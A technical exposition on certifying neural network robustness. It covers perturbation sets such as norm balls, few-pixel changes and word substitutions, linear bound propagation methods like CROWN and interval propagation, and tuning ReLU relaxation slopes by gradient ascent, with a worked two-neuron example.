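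For all three norms, computing separate bounds over the ball and the pixel range and keeping the better one is not enough to find the minimum over their intersection. In the ℓ1 case, the ball alone allows a fall of 0.3 and the pixel range alone allows 0.42, but their intersection allows only 0.185.

Hein and Andriushchenko consider the reverse problem, which is to find the smallest perturbation that changes the decision while the input stays in a constraint set such as the pixel range. For the linear approximation of a classifier, they solve it in O(d log d) steps for d inputs. In the example, the pixel range also raises the exact robust radius a great deal:

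| Norm | Fall at ε = 0.1, whole ball | Fall at ε = 0.1, with pixel range | Robust radius, whole ball | Robust radius, with pixel range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.450 | 0.220 | 0.089 | 0.460 |
| ℓ2 | 0.320 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.463 |
| ℓ1 | 0.300 | 0.185 | 0.133 | 0.530 |

The two larger weights belong to pixels near the ends of their ranges. Once these pixels have lowered the margin by 0.17, the third pixel must supply the remaining 0.23, and it lowers the margin by only 0.5 per unit of change. The range limits help less for most images, and they make no difference at ε = 0.1 if every pixel is mid-grey.

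In practice, restricting the ball to the valid pixel range matters most for ℓ1, because the usual radii are much larger. Croce and Hein give 12 as a typical ℓ1 radius, compared with 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. Without the restriction, the worst perturbation at radius 12 would move a single coordinate by 12 times its full range. With it, the perturbation has to be spread over more coordinates. In an image with uniformly random values, a coordinate can move by half a unit on average before leaving the range, and Croce and Hein calculate that the worst perturbation changes more than 2ε coordinates, or more than 24 at this radius.

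Earlier versions of projected gradient descent for ℓ1 also handled the pixel range badly, projecting each step onto the ball and then clipping the result to the range. Croce and Hein prove that the clipped point is never farther from the original image than the exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel range, and is often closer. The attacks therefore left part of the perturbation set unexplored, and published figures for ℓ1 robustness were too high. The exact projection needs only one multiplier and takes O(d log d) steps.

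### A limited number of changed pixels

Some attacks change only a few pixels but may change them completely. The perturbation set then contains every image with valid pixel values that differs from the original in at most k pixels. Researchers call this set an ℓ0 ball, although the number of changed pixels isn't a norm, since doubling a perturbation doesn't double the count. The count therefore has no dual norm. The set also isn't convex. For example, when k = 1, two images in the set can each differ from the original in a different pixel, and their average then differs in two pixels and falls outside the set.

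The linear problem is still easy because the effects of different pixels add up. Changing pixel i alone can lower the margin by at most g_i = |w_i|r_i, so the largest fall from changing up to k pixels is the sum of the k largest g_i. In the example, the g_i are 0.15, 0.02 and 0.25. The third pixel has the smallest weight but the most room to move, so changing it lowers the margin the most, by 0.25. Changing the first pixel as well lowers the margin by 0.40 in total, to exactly zero, so the prediction is robust to one changed pixel but not to two.

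Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen call this rule top-t, where t is the number of pixels that may change. The computation it needs grows linearly with the size of the image. They credit the idea to two papers from 2020 that covered only greyscale images, and extend it to colour by adding the gains of a pixel's three channels. Dvijotham and colleagues describe a variant in which each of the k changes is at most ε. The gains are then |w_i| · min(ε, r_i), and at ε = 0.1 the gains from two changes add up to 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

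Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also describe the hull exactly. They measure how far each pixel moves as a fraction of the room available in that direction. The hull consists of the images in the pixel range whose fractions add up to at most t. Without the pixel-range limit, the set would be a stretched ℓ1 ball. The share of this ball's volume outside the hull shrinks exponentially to zero as the number of pixels grows.

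The nearly equal volumes are misleading because a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, and corners contain very little volume. The stretched ball has corners where a single pixel moves t times as far as its range allows, so its bound is t times the largest gain. For two changes in the example, this bound is 0.50 instead of 0.40. The pixel range alone, with no limit on the number of changes, gives 0.42, which is tighter than the stretched ball's bound even though the pixel range has a vastly larger volume in high dimensions. The pixel range alone also did better than the stretched ball in the experiments on real networks when more than four pixels could change.

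Minimising the linear bound exactly is often not enough to certify a network. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen put the top-t rule into a bound-propagation verifier and let the adversary change any one pixel. The verifier certified 94 of 97 robust predictions on a fully connected network for handwritten digits that had been trained on attacked images. It certified none of 94 on a large convolutional network for the same digits, and none on three networks for clothing and colour photographs. A complete verifier had established that these predictions were robust, so the failures came from a linear bound that was too loose.

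Verifiers therefore split the problem into smaller ones, each covering a group of pixels. CoVerD, a complete verifier for few-pixel attacks, chooses the groups so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one of them. It checks each group with all other pixels fixed, and splits the groups that fail. It originally let every pixel in a group change at once, so the perturbation set for each group was a box. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced this box with the top-t rule, which made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

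*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem more flexibly. Each case consists of a set S of pixels and a number l, and allows at most k − l changes outside S. The largest fall again has a closed form, which is the sum of the l largest gains within S and the k − l largest gains among all the pixels not yet used. In the example with k = 2, if S contains only the second pixel and l = 1, the largest fall is 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27, down from 0.40. The cases for the first and third pixels still allow 0.40, so the split does not reduce the overall largest fall for a linear margin. It helps with a network because each case gives the hidden neurons narrower pre-activation bounds.

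A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels. For five-pixel perturbations, with a limit of half an hour per image, Deng and colleagues certified 641 of 740 predictions that known attacks had not broken. CoVerD certified 375 with the top-t rule and 100 without it. The networks were small, with at most about 4,500 neurons, and classified greyscale images. For six-pixel perturbations, the share that FocusBranch certified ranged from 8.5% to 88.7%, depending on the network.

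### Word substitutions with a budget

In text, the adversary might replace words with synonyms, so the perturbation set is a finite list of sentences. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) allows the adversary to replace every word. A sentence of 20 words with four substitutes each then has 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴, variants. A language network first turns each word into a vector, called its embedding. For a linear function of the embeddings, each word contributes a separate term, so the verifier evaluates only 100 terms and keeps the lowest for each word.

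Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, which introduced the verification library auto_LiRPA, limit how many words the attacker may replace. They find the minimum by dynamic programming, which builds the answer from shorter versions of the same problem. Let c_i be the contribution of the original word i and s_i the lowest contribution among its substitutes. Let F(i, j) be the lowest total for the first i words with at most j replacements. Then

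F(i, j) = min( F(i − 1, j) + c_i, F(i − 1, j − 1) + s_i ),

starting from F(0, j) = 0. The first option keeps word i, and the second replaces it and uses one unit of the budget, so it is available only when j is at least 1. For n words and a budget of k, the table has about nk entries, and the last one plus the constant term of the linear bound gives the exact minimum.

Suppose the worst substitutes for three words would lower the margin by 0.25, 0.08 and 0.03. The margin can then fall by 0.25 with a budget of one word, by 0.33 with a budget of two, and by 0.36 with no limit. Since every replacement uses one unit of the budget and the reductions add up, the largest possible fall with a budget of k is again the sum of the k largest reductions, and sorting would have been enough to find it. Dynamic programming becomes necessary if replacements use different amounts of the budget, for instance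 if a rarer synonym uses two units.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen suggest treating text like a colour image, with a box around the embeddings of each word and its substitutes. This is sound, but it can be looser than checking the substitutes individually, because a corner of the box may combine coordinates from different words.

### Sets that are too large or too small

A lower bound over a set also holds over every subset. A verifier that ignores the pixel range, or replaces a list of synonyms with a box that contains them, is therefore still sound, though its bound may be looser. For few-pixel attacks the looser bound is useless, because the smallest box that contains all one-pixel changes is the whole pixel range, and no useful classifier gives every image the same label.

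A perturbation set smaller than the real threat is more dangerous than one that is too large, because the certificate then leaves out some real perturbations even if the inner minimum is exact. Restricting the ball to inputs between 0 and 1 is correct only if the deployed system enforces that range, and a synonym certificate covers only substitutions on its synonym list.

Mismatched units cause similar errors. If a network rescales each pixel value by subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.25, the pixel range becomes −2 to 2, and a radius of 0.1 becomes 0.4. A verifier that still clips inputs to between 0 and 1 keeps only a quarter of the range. An ℓ0 bound on a colour image can count either pixels or the three numbers in each pixel. Deng and colleagues count changed pixels, whereas the ℓ0 bound in auto_LiRPA counts changed numbers. A certificate for three changed numbers covers one fully changed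 pixel, but not three fully changed pixels.

The formula for cardinality constraints in the appendix of Dvijotham and colleagues applies to inputs with at most k non-zero entries, but the threat model in their main text allows at most k entries to differ from the original. For x̂ = (0.05, 0.98, 0.5) and k = 1, the set in the appendix doesn't contain x̂, which has three non-zero entries. Applying the formula to the perturbation x − x̂, with each entry between −x̂_i and 1 − x̂_i, corrects this and gives the sum of the k largest gains.

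## Bounding a network by a linear function of its input

To apply the exact formulas for linear functions to a network, a verifier needs a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the perturbation set C. Bound propagation constructs one by working backwards from the margin to the input. Weight matrices are already linear, so bound propagation approximates only the unstable ReLUs.

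### Two lines around a ReLU

Take an unstable neuron with pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u. A linear relaxation encloses its output between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for l ≤ z ≤ u and any α between 0 and 1.

The lower line, αz, passes through the origin and never rises above the ReLU, because αz is at most z for positive z and at most zero for negative z. The upper line joins (l, 0) and (u, u) on the ReLU's graph. The graph is convex, so it stays below this line between the two points. Outside the interval the ReLU rises above the line, so a verifier that uses wrong values of l and u can issue a false certificate.

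The values of l and u determine the upper line, but the slope α of the lower line is free. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN, which sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. This rule minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is (αl² + (1 − α)u²)/2, which is linear in α and therefore smallest at α = 0 or α = 1. Another common default sets α = 0 for every unstable neuron.

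Stable neurons need no relaxation, because they are already linear over C.

### From the margin back to the input

Suppose each hidden layer computes z = Wa′ + b from the previous layer's outputs a′, and then a = ReLU(z). The verifier proceeds as follows.

1. It writes the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs, m = vᵀa + d, where v is the last row of weights. This is exact.
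2. It replaces each output a_j by a line in z_j. If v_j is positive, a smaller a_j gives a smaller margin, so the verifier uses the lower line. If v_j is negative, a larger a_j gives a smaller margin, so it uses the upper line. The result is a bound m ≥ v′ᵀz + d′.
3. It substitutes z = Wa′ + b. The coefficients of a′ are then Wᵀv′ and the constant is d′ + bᵀv′. This step is exact too.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each earlier layer until only the input x is left.

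In step 2, a lower line multiplies the coefficient v_j by α_j and leaves the constant unchanged. An upper line multiplies v_j by u_j/(u_j − l_j) and adds −v_j u_j l_j/(u_j − l_j) to the constant. Since v_j and l_j are both negative here, this lowers the constant.

The end result has the form m(x) ≥ wᵀx + c for every x in C. For a norm ball, the verifier concretises it with the dual norm:

min over x in C of m(x) ≥ wᵀx₀ + c − ε‖w‖_q.

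If no neuron is unstable, every step is an equality. The vector w is then the gradient of the margin, and the certificate is exact for the network as well as for the linear bound. To get an upper bound on the margin, the verifier swaps the two lines in step 2.

Each unstable neuron can have its own α, and the bound is valid for any values between 0 and 1 (Xu et al., *Fast and Complete*).

### Network A

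A small example, network A, shows how much the slope matters. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and the margin

m(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 2) − 0.8.

The original input is x₀ = (0, 0), and the perturbation set is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1. By the box formula, the first neuron's pre-activation ranges over 0 ± (2 + 1), or [−3, 3], so this neuron is unstable. The second neuron's pre-activation ranges over 2 ± (1 + 0.5), or [0.5, 3.5], so it is always on.

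Both outputs have the coefficient 1 in the margin, so the verifier uses the lower line α(2x₁ + x₂) for the first neuron. It passes the second through unchanged. Adding up gives

m(x) ≥ (2α − 1)x₁ + (α + 0.5)x₂ + 1.2,

and the minimum of the right-hand side over the box is 1.2 − |2α − 1| − |α + 0.5|. At α = 0 this is 1.2 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.3, and at α = 1 it is 1.2 − 1 − 1.5 = −1.3. Neither proves anything.

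The prediction is nevertheless robust. The smallest margin is 0.2, at the input (0.5, −1), where the first neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero. (If 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the margin is −x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2, and if 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, it is x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.2. Both expressions are smallest at this point.)

The dual-norm formula gives the exact minimum of both linear bounds. At α = 1, the minimum is at (−1, −1), where the lower line gives −3 for the first neuron, but the neuron's actual output is 0 and the network's actual margin is 1.7. At α = 0, the minimum is at (1, −1), where the lower line gives 0, but the neuron's actual output is 1 and the actual margin is 0.7. The actual margin is positive at both points, so the network classifies both inputs correctly.

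The area rule cannot choose α in this example, because u = |l| = 3 makes the area between the lower line and the ReLU 4.5 for every α. CROWN breaks the tie with α = 1, which gives the loosest bound. The rule depends only on the neuron's own input range, not on how its slope combines with the rest of the network. A slope of ½ would cancel the coefficient of x₁ and give a bound of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, the true minimum.

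The defaults succeed at smaller radii. For a ball of radius ε, the bound is 1.2 − 1.5ε at α = 0 and 1.2 − 2.5ε at α = 1, so they certify radii up to 0.8 and 0.48 respectively, compared with a true robust radius of 1.2.

### Bounds for the hidden neurons

Relaxing a neuron requires lower and upper bounds, l and u, on its pre-activation. In the first layer, the dual-norm formula gives these bounds exactly. For a neuron in the second layer, the verifier treats the pre-activation as it would the margin. It propagates linear bounds back to the input and applies the formula there, once for l and once for u. The third layer uses the bounds from the first two, and so on up to the margin. A network with 10,000 hidden neurons therefore requires about 20,000 applications of the formula before the verifier can bound the margin.

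To see how this works, add a second hidden layer to network A with a neuron whose pre-activation is

z₃ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 2) − 2.

To bound the new neuron's input from above, the verifier replaces the first ReLU by its upper line, 3(z + 3)/6 = 0.5z + 1.5. With z = 2x₁ + x₂, this line is x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.5. Subtracting the second neuron's output and the constant 2 leaves 2x₁ − 2.5, which is at most −0.5 on the box. The new neuron's input is therefore always negative there, so the verifier can treat its output as exactly zero in later steps.

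Loose bounds in an early layer widen the gap between the two lines, which loosens the next layer's bounds and causes more of its neurons to count as unstable.

### Interval propagation

Interval bound propagation takes less computation and concretises after every layer. It applies the box formula to each layer separately, using only the intervals that contain the layer's inputs. If these intervals have centres c and radii r, the pre-activation intervals have centres Wc + b and radii |W|r, where |W| is the entrywise absolute value of W. The ReLU then acts on the two ends of each interval. Under ℓ1 or ℓ2 perturbations, the dual norm enters only at the first layer, because the inputs to every later layer are bounded by a box.

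Interval propagation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, but it discards the information that different neurons depend on the same inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a simple example. Let x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The sum y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, so it lies in [−2, 2], and backward propagation finds exactly this range. Interval propagation bounds y₁ and y₂ separately by [−2, 2], so it bounds their sum by [−4, 4].

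The same thing happens to the extra neuron z₃. In network A, the first ReLU outputs at most 3 and the second at least 0.5, so the interval method gives z₃ an upper limit of 3 − 0.5 − 2 = 0.5. The method therefore classifies z₃ as unstable, although the neuron never turns on.

The methods compare as follows for the margin of network A itself. Fast-Lin, a forerunner of CROWN, would use the slope ½.

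| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Upper bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −0.3 | 5.7 |
| Backward propagation, α = 0 | −0.3 | 3.7 |
| Backward propagation, α = 1 | −1.3 | 3.7 |
| Backward propagation, α = ½ | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| True range | 0.2 | 3.7 |

CROWN's default does worse here than plain intervals. *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* proves that interval propagation is a special case of CROWN in which both lines are flat, at the heights ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). It also proves that backward propagation is at least as tight as intervals, provided that the sloped lines lie at least as close to the activation as the flat ones. This guarantee covers the line with α = 0 but not the line with α = 1, which falls below zero for negative z, where the flat line stays at zero.

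On real networks, backward propagation usually gives much tighter bounds. The same supplement reports the average width of the bounds on the ten scores of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier. A forward variant, which passes linear bounds one layer at a time from the input to the output, gave bounds ten to a thousand times tighter than intervals over a broad range of radii. CROWN-IBP, a hybrid that uses intervals for the hidden neurons and a backward pass only for the scores, gave looser bounds than the forward variant by a similar factor. Tight bounds on the scores evidently depend on tight bounds inside the network. The area rule for α also generally did better than α = 0 in these tests, unlike on network A.

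The advantage nearly disappears on networks trained with interval bounds, because most of their neurons are always off and both methods treat such neurons exactly. The supplement reports a test of this explanation in which the ReLUs in one such network were replaced with leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs, with the weights unchanged. At a slope of 0.01, the linear bounds were again much tighter than the intervals.

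### From Fast-Lin to general computation graphs

Several groups developed backward bound propagation independently in 2018 and 2019. Wong and Kolter relaxed the verification problem to a linear program and derived their bound from its Lagrangian dual. Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, used the same slope for both lines, so that α = u/(u − l). CROWN allowed the slopes to differ. DeepPoly, by Singh and colleagues, derived much the same relaxation using abstract interpretation, a technique for proving properties of computer programs.

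Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin by the average radius that each could certify on 100 images, against one randomly chosen rival class per image. Finding this radius takes a binary search over ε. The verifier has to repeat the whole computation for each trial value, because the pre-activation bounds depend on ε, and the lines and final coefficients depend on those bounds. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN raised the average ℓ∞ radius from 0.00134 to 0.00169 (26%) and took 17 seconds per image instead of 9. On a four-layer MNIST network the improvement was 21%. So the area rule works better on average than parallel lines, even though Fast-Lin's slope is perfect for network A. The CIFAR-10 radii are still tiny. If pixel values span a range of 1, then 0.00169 is less than half of one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

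CROWN also extended the method beyond ReLU. The S-shaped functions tanh, sigmoid and arctan are convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. If the whole interval lies to the right, the chord between its end points is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound. If it lies to the left, the chord is the upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. If the interval contains zero, each bounding line passes through one end point and touches the curve on the other side of zero, at a point found by binary search. On the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, these functions took roughly 20% more time than ReLU.

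Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing some of the lines with parabolas. A parabola can follow the activation more closely, but the final bound is then quadratic in x, so the dual-norm formula no longer gives its minimum over the ball. They chose the parabolas to make the minimisation convex and solved it by projected gradient descent, which is an inner search that linear bounds avoid.

Until 2020, researchers derived and programmed the backward pass separately for each type of network. The library auto_LiRPA, by Xu and colleagues, automated this, much as deep-learning software automates the computation of gradients. It represents a network as a graph of elementary operations and needs only one rule per type of operation, which turns a linear bound on the operation's output into a linear bound on its inputs. Some outputs feed several later operations, as in residual networks, where a shortcut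 carries a layer's output past the next few layers. The library then adds up the coefficients from all the later operations before continuing towards the input. This allowed Xu and colleagues to handle architectures such as DenseNet, ResNeXt and Transformers, for which a derivation by hand is laborious.

They also treat a network's weights as inputs to their graphs, so the same procedure can bound the effect of perturbing the weights. They use this to bound how much the training loss can rise when the weights move within an ℓ2 ball.

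### What takes the time and memory

Bounding the hidden neurons takes most of the computing time. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, bounding all the neurons in layer k takes about k multiplications of n × n matrices, each requiring about n³ operations. Summing over the layers gives the total of order m²n³ that Zhang and colleagues report. An ordinary forward pass for one input takes about mn² operations. With four layers of 1,024 neurons, computing the bounds therefore takes around 4,000 times as many operations as a forward pass, ignoring constant factors. Even so, CROWN computed bounds for networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core.

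Backward propagation needs more memory for convolutional networks. Their filters have few weights because each filter is reused across the image, but the method has to store a coefficient for each pair of a neuron it is bounding and a neuron in the current layer. Two layers with 64 channels of 32 × 32 positions have 65,536 neurons each. With 3 × 3 filters, there are only 36,864 weights between them, but a full matrix of coefficients has 4.3 billion entries and takes 17 gigabytes at the usual four bytes each. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier in the supplement's comparison, full CROWN exceeded the 12 gigabytes of memory on the graphics processor (GPU) and needed about half an hour per image on an ordinary processor, so the comparison left it out.

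One remedy is to stop the backward pass after v layers and insert the linear bounds already computed for the layer it has reached. Computation then grows with depth m as vm rather than m². With v = 1, the method becomes the forward variant, whose largest matrix has one row per neuron in a layer and one column per input coordinate.

CROWN-IBP saves more because it runs the backward pass only for the margins. When Xu and colleagues trained a ResNeXt on CIFAR-10, training with interval bounds took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training and used 2.4 times the memory. Training with CROWN-IBP took 9 times as long as ordinary training and used 9.2 times the memory, mainly because each class needs its own set of coefficients. It ran out of memory on two of their four architectures.

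Avoiding full passes also helps verifiers that split a problem into many cases, since each case would need its own pass. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou et al.) reports that existing implementations compute the hidden neurons' bounds once at the start and keep them fixed. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full pass can take 10 seconds per case. If a case only shrinks the input box, the verifier can keep the old linear functions and concretise them over the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds. These bounds are valid but usually looser than those from a new pass, because the lines bounding each ReLU were computed for the larger box.

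In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested whether a second GPU helps. Their largest network had 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose weights alone fill about 4 gigabytes. Running CROWN on 2,048 inputs at once used 26.8 gigabytes on one GPU. Splitting both the weights and the coefficients between two GPUs reduced this to 13.5 gigabytes on each.

For deeper networks, this way of splitting made the bounds looser. Computing tighter bounds for the hidden neurons would have required the GPUs to communicate at every step, so the implementation used interval bounds for the neurons inside the split layers. Some bounds loosened by up to 5.6 on a four-layer benchmark network and by up to 792 on a six-layer one. All of them remained sound, but a lower bound on a margin can't certify robustness when it is too low by hundreds.

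The second scheme splits only the stored weights across GPUs and reassembles each matrix just before the verifier uses it. This leaves the arithmetic unchanged, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. Peak memory on wide networks fell by 34% to 39%. Each GPU still holds all the coefficients, which limits how much more memory the scheme could save with more than the two GPUs used in the experiments.

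The scheme saved no memory once the verifier also tuned the slopes and split the problem into cases. The verifier then stored a separate slope α for each neuron in each case, for every quantity it bounded. For a six-layer MNIST network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes.

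## Tuning the bound by gradient ascent

In network A, the slope of one line determined whether the verifier could certify the prediction. Larger networks have thousands of such slopes, and no fixed rule sets them all well. A verifier can instead treat the bound as a function of the slopes and increase it by gradient ascent.

Let α stand for the whole list of slopes, one per unstable neuron, and let w(α)ᵀx + c(α) be the linear lower bound that backward propagation produces with them. The dual-norm formula gives its minimum over the ball, so the best bound in the family is

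max over α of g(α), where g(α) = w(α)ᵀx₀ + c(α) − ε‖w(α)‖_q

and every slope stays between 0 and 1.

The perturbation no longer appears in g, because a dual norm has replaced the inner minimisation. This leaves a function of α built from matrix products and a norm, which deep-learning software can differentiate automatically. The gradient exists except at kinks. These occur where the dual norm has them, for example where a coordinate of w passes through zero under ℓ∞. They can also occur where a coefficient in the backward pass changes sign and the verifier switches between a neuron's lower and upper line.

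Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Beta-CROWN* that the slope α_j is a free variable in a given bound only if neuron j is unstable and its coefficient in the backward pass is non-negative. If the coefficient is negative, the verifier uses the upper line, so α_j does not appear in the bound.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes the objective in the same form and adds that the best linear lower bound is exact. The constant function equal to the network's true minimum is one such bound, but finding an exact bound is as hard as the original problem. The slopes describe a much smaller family of bounds, which a program can search but which may not contain an exact one.

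### Stopping the search early

Since g(α) is a valid lower bound for every allowed α, a poor step size or a bug in the gradient code can leave the bound loose but can't make it false. This holds as long as the slopes stay in range and the program evaluates g itself correctly. The verifier can therefore stop as soon as the bound is positive. In network A, any slope between 0.3 and about 0.567 is enough to certify the prediction.

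This also means that nobody has to trust the optimiser. TorchLean, a library for the Lean proof assistant, has an α-CROWN configuration that stores the slopes, so a separate program can tune them before Lean replays the certificate.

A numerical search for the worst perturbation cannot safely stop early. For network A, a ball of radius 1.3 exceeds the robust radius of 1.2, and the smallest margin is −0.1, so the prediction is not robust. At slope α = ½, the linear bound is x₂ + 1.2. A program that minimises this bound by gradient descent from the centre and stops after one step of 0.25 reaches x₂ = −0.25 and reports 0.95, a false certificate. The dual-norm formula gives the exact minimum directly, 1.2 − 1.3 = −0.1, and no other slope gives a higher value.

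### Differentiating through the minimum

Let L(x, α) = w(α)ᵀx + c(α), so that g(α) is the minimum of L(x, α) over the perturbation set C. Changing α changes the linear function and may also move the point x* where it is smallest. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, shows that one can ignore this movement when differentiating g. One finds x*, holds it fixed and differentiates L(x*, α) with respect to α. The theorem requires C to be closed and bounded, and L and its derivative in α to be continuous. If x* is unique, the result is the gradient of g.

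The reason is short. For any other slopes α′, the minimum over C is no larger than the value at x*, so

g(α′) ≤ L(x*, α′), with equality at α′ = α.

The graph of g therefore lies below the graph of L(x*, ·) and touches it at α. Because the two graphs touch without crossing, they have the same slope at α if both are smooth there.

Differentiating the closed formula directly gives the same answer. The gradient of −ε‖w‖_q with respect to w is the worst perturbation, so automatic differentiation substitutes x* without any special instruction.

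For a neuron in the first hidden layer, L contains the term v_jα_jz_j(x), where v_j ≥ 0 is the neuron's coefficient in the backward pass. The derivative with respect to α_j is v_jz_j(x*), where z_j(x*) is the neuron's input at the worst point x*. If that input is positive, a steeper line lies higher at x* and raises the bound, and if it is negative, a flatter line does. For neurons in later layers, computing the input at x* requires replacing the earlier ReLUs with their lines.

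In network A, v = 1 and the neuron's input is 2x₁ + x₂. At α = 0 the worst point is (1, −1), so the derivative is +1. At α = 1 the worst point is (−1, −1), and the derivative is −3. Gradient ascent from α = 0 with a step size of 0.25 goes as follows:

| Step | α | Bound | Worst point | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.3 | (1, −1) | +1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.05 | (1, −1) | +1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | (t, −1), any t from −1 to 1 | −1 (one choice of several) |
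| 3 | 0.25 | −0.05 | (1, −1) | +1 |

Two steps reach the optimum and the third leaves it again. At α = ½ the coefficient of x₁ is zero, so x₁ can take any value in the box without changing the minimum, and g has a kink. There is no gradient there, but there are supergradients. A supergradient of g at α is a vector s that satisfies

g(α′) ≤ g(α) + sᵀ(α′ − α) for every α′.

In network A, L is linear in α, so the inequality above shows that the neuron's input at any minimiser is a supergradient. At α = ½ these inputs are 2t − 1 and range from −3 to 1. Standard software sets the derivative of |v| at v = 0 to 0, which corresponds to t = 0 and gives the supergradient −1.

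Setting t = ½ gives a supergradient of zero, so the inequality becomes g(α′) ≤ g(½) and α = ½ is optimal. The corresponding point (½, −1) is also the network's true worst input.

A supergradient step can lower the bound, as step 3 does, and with a fixed step size the iterates oscillate between 0.25 and 0.5 indefinitely. Shrinking the steps helps. Keeping the best value seen so far takes almost no extra computation and is sound because every value is a valid bound.

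Soundness depends on clipping the slopes to [0, 1]. With a step size of 0.5, the first step from α = 1 gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. At z = −3, a line with that slope has the value 1.5, which is above the ReLU's output of 0. The verifier therefore has to reset the slope to 0 before evaluating the bound.

### The best slope depends on the norm

The coefficients of network A's linear bound are (2α − 1, α + 0.5) whatever the norm, and only the dual norm applied to them changes. In each case, the second neuron stays active over the unit ball.

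| Norm of the perturbation | Bound g(α) | At α = 0 | At α = 1 | Best α | Best bound | Worst input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1.2 − \|2α − 1\| − \|α + 0.5\| | −0.3 | −1.3 | ½ | 0.2 | (½, −1) |
| ℓ2 | 1.2 − √(5α² − 3α + 1.25) | 0.082 | −0.603 | 0.3 | 0.306 | (0.447, −0.894) |
| ℓ1 | 1.2 − max(\|2α − 1\|, \|α + 0.5\|) | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1/6 | 0.533 | (⅓, −⅔) |

Under all three norms, the first neuron's input ranges over an interval symmetric about zero, so CROWN's area rule ties and defaults to α = 1, which gives no certificate. The best slope varies with the norm because the worst point does. At each optimum, the first neuron's input is exactly zero at the worst point, as the gradient rule requires.

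Under ℓ2 the bound has no kink here. One gradient ascent step from α = 0 with step size 0.25 gives α = 0.335 and a bound of 0.302, close to the best possible 0.306.

### Why tuning closes the gap in network A

All three tuned bounds in the table equal the network's true minimum. This follows from a way of writing the ReLU:

ReLU(t) = max over α in [0, 1] of αt.

For positive t the maximum is at α = 1, and for negative t at α = 0. Substituting this for network A's unstable neuron turns the margin into m(x) = max over α of L(x, α). The true minimum and the tuned bound are then the same two operations in opposite orders:

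true minimum = min over x of max over α of L(x, α),

tuned bound = max over α of min over x of L(x, α).

The second expression can never exceed the first, because the slope in the first may depend on x, whereas the verifier must use one slope for the whole ball. The minimax theorem guarantees that the two are equal if both sets are convex, closed and bounded, and L is linear in x for fixed α and linear in α for fixed x. Network A meets all these conditions.

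If C is not convex, the swap can fail, as it does for the earlier margin |x| − ½ when only x = −1 and x = 1 are allowed. Choosing slopes separately for each point gives ½, but using the same slopes for both gives at most −½.

The argument covers any network with one hidden layer whose unstable neurons all have non-negative output weights. It fails if an unstable neuron has a negative output weight, because the verifier must then use the upper line for that neuron. This line is fixed and lies above the ReLU, so maximising over α cannot recover the ReLU.

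*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies another case without a gap. If the inputs of a single ReLU layer range independently over their intervals, the tuned bound is exact for any weighted sum of the outputs, whether the weights are positive or negative. For a negative weight, the worst case is the top end of the interval, where the upper line meets the ReLU. In a real network, the neurons share the same input coordinates, so their inputs are not independent.

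### Several hidden layers

With one hidden layer, g is a minimum of functions that are linear in α, so it is concave. Any local maximum is therefore global, and supergradient ascent with suitably shrinking steps converges to it. This guarantee does not hold with more hidden layers.

The bound multiplies slopes from different layers, so it can fail to be concave in them. For an input x between −1 and 1, both neurons in the margin ReLU(ReLU(x) − ½) are unstable. Replacing the outer neuron and then the inner one with their lower lines gives α₂(α₁x − ½), whose minimum is −α₂(α₁ + ½). This minimum is −½ at (α₁, α₂) = (0, 1) and 0 at (1, 0). At the midpoint, (½, ½), it is −½, which is below the average of −¼, so the bound is not concave. Gradient ascent can still work without concavity. In this example, lowering α₂ always raises the bound, so gradient ascent reaches the best value, 0.

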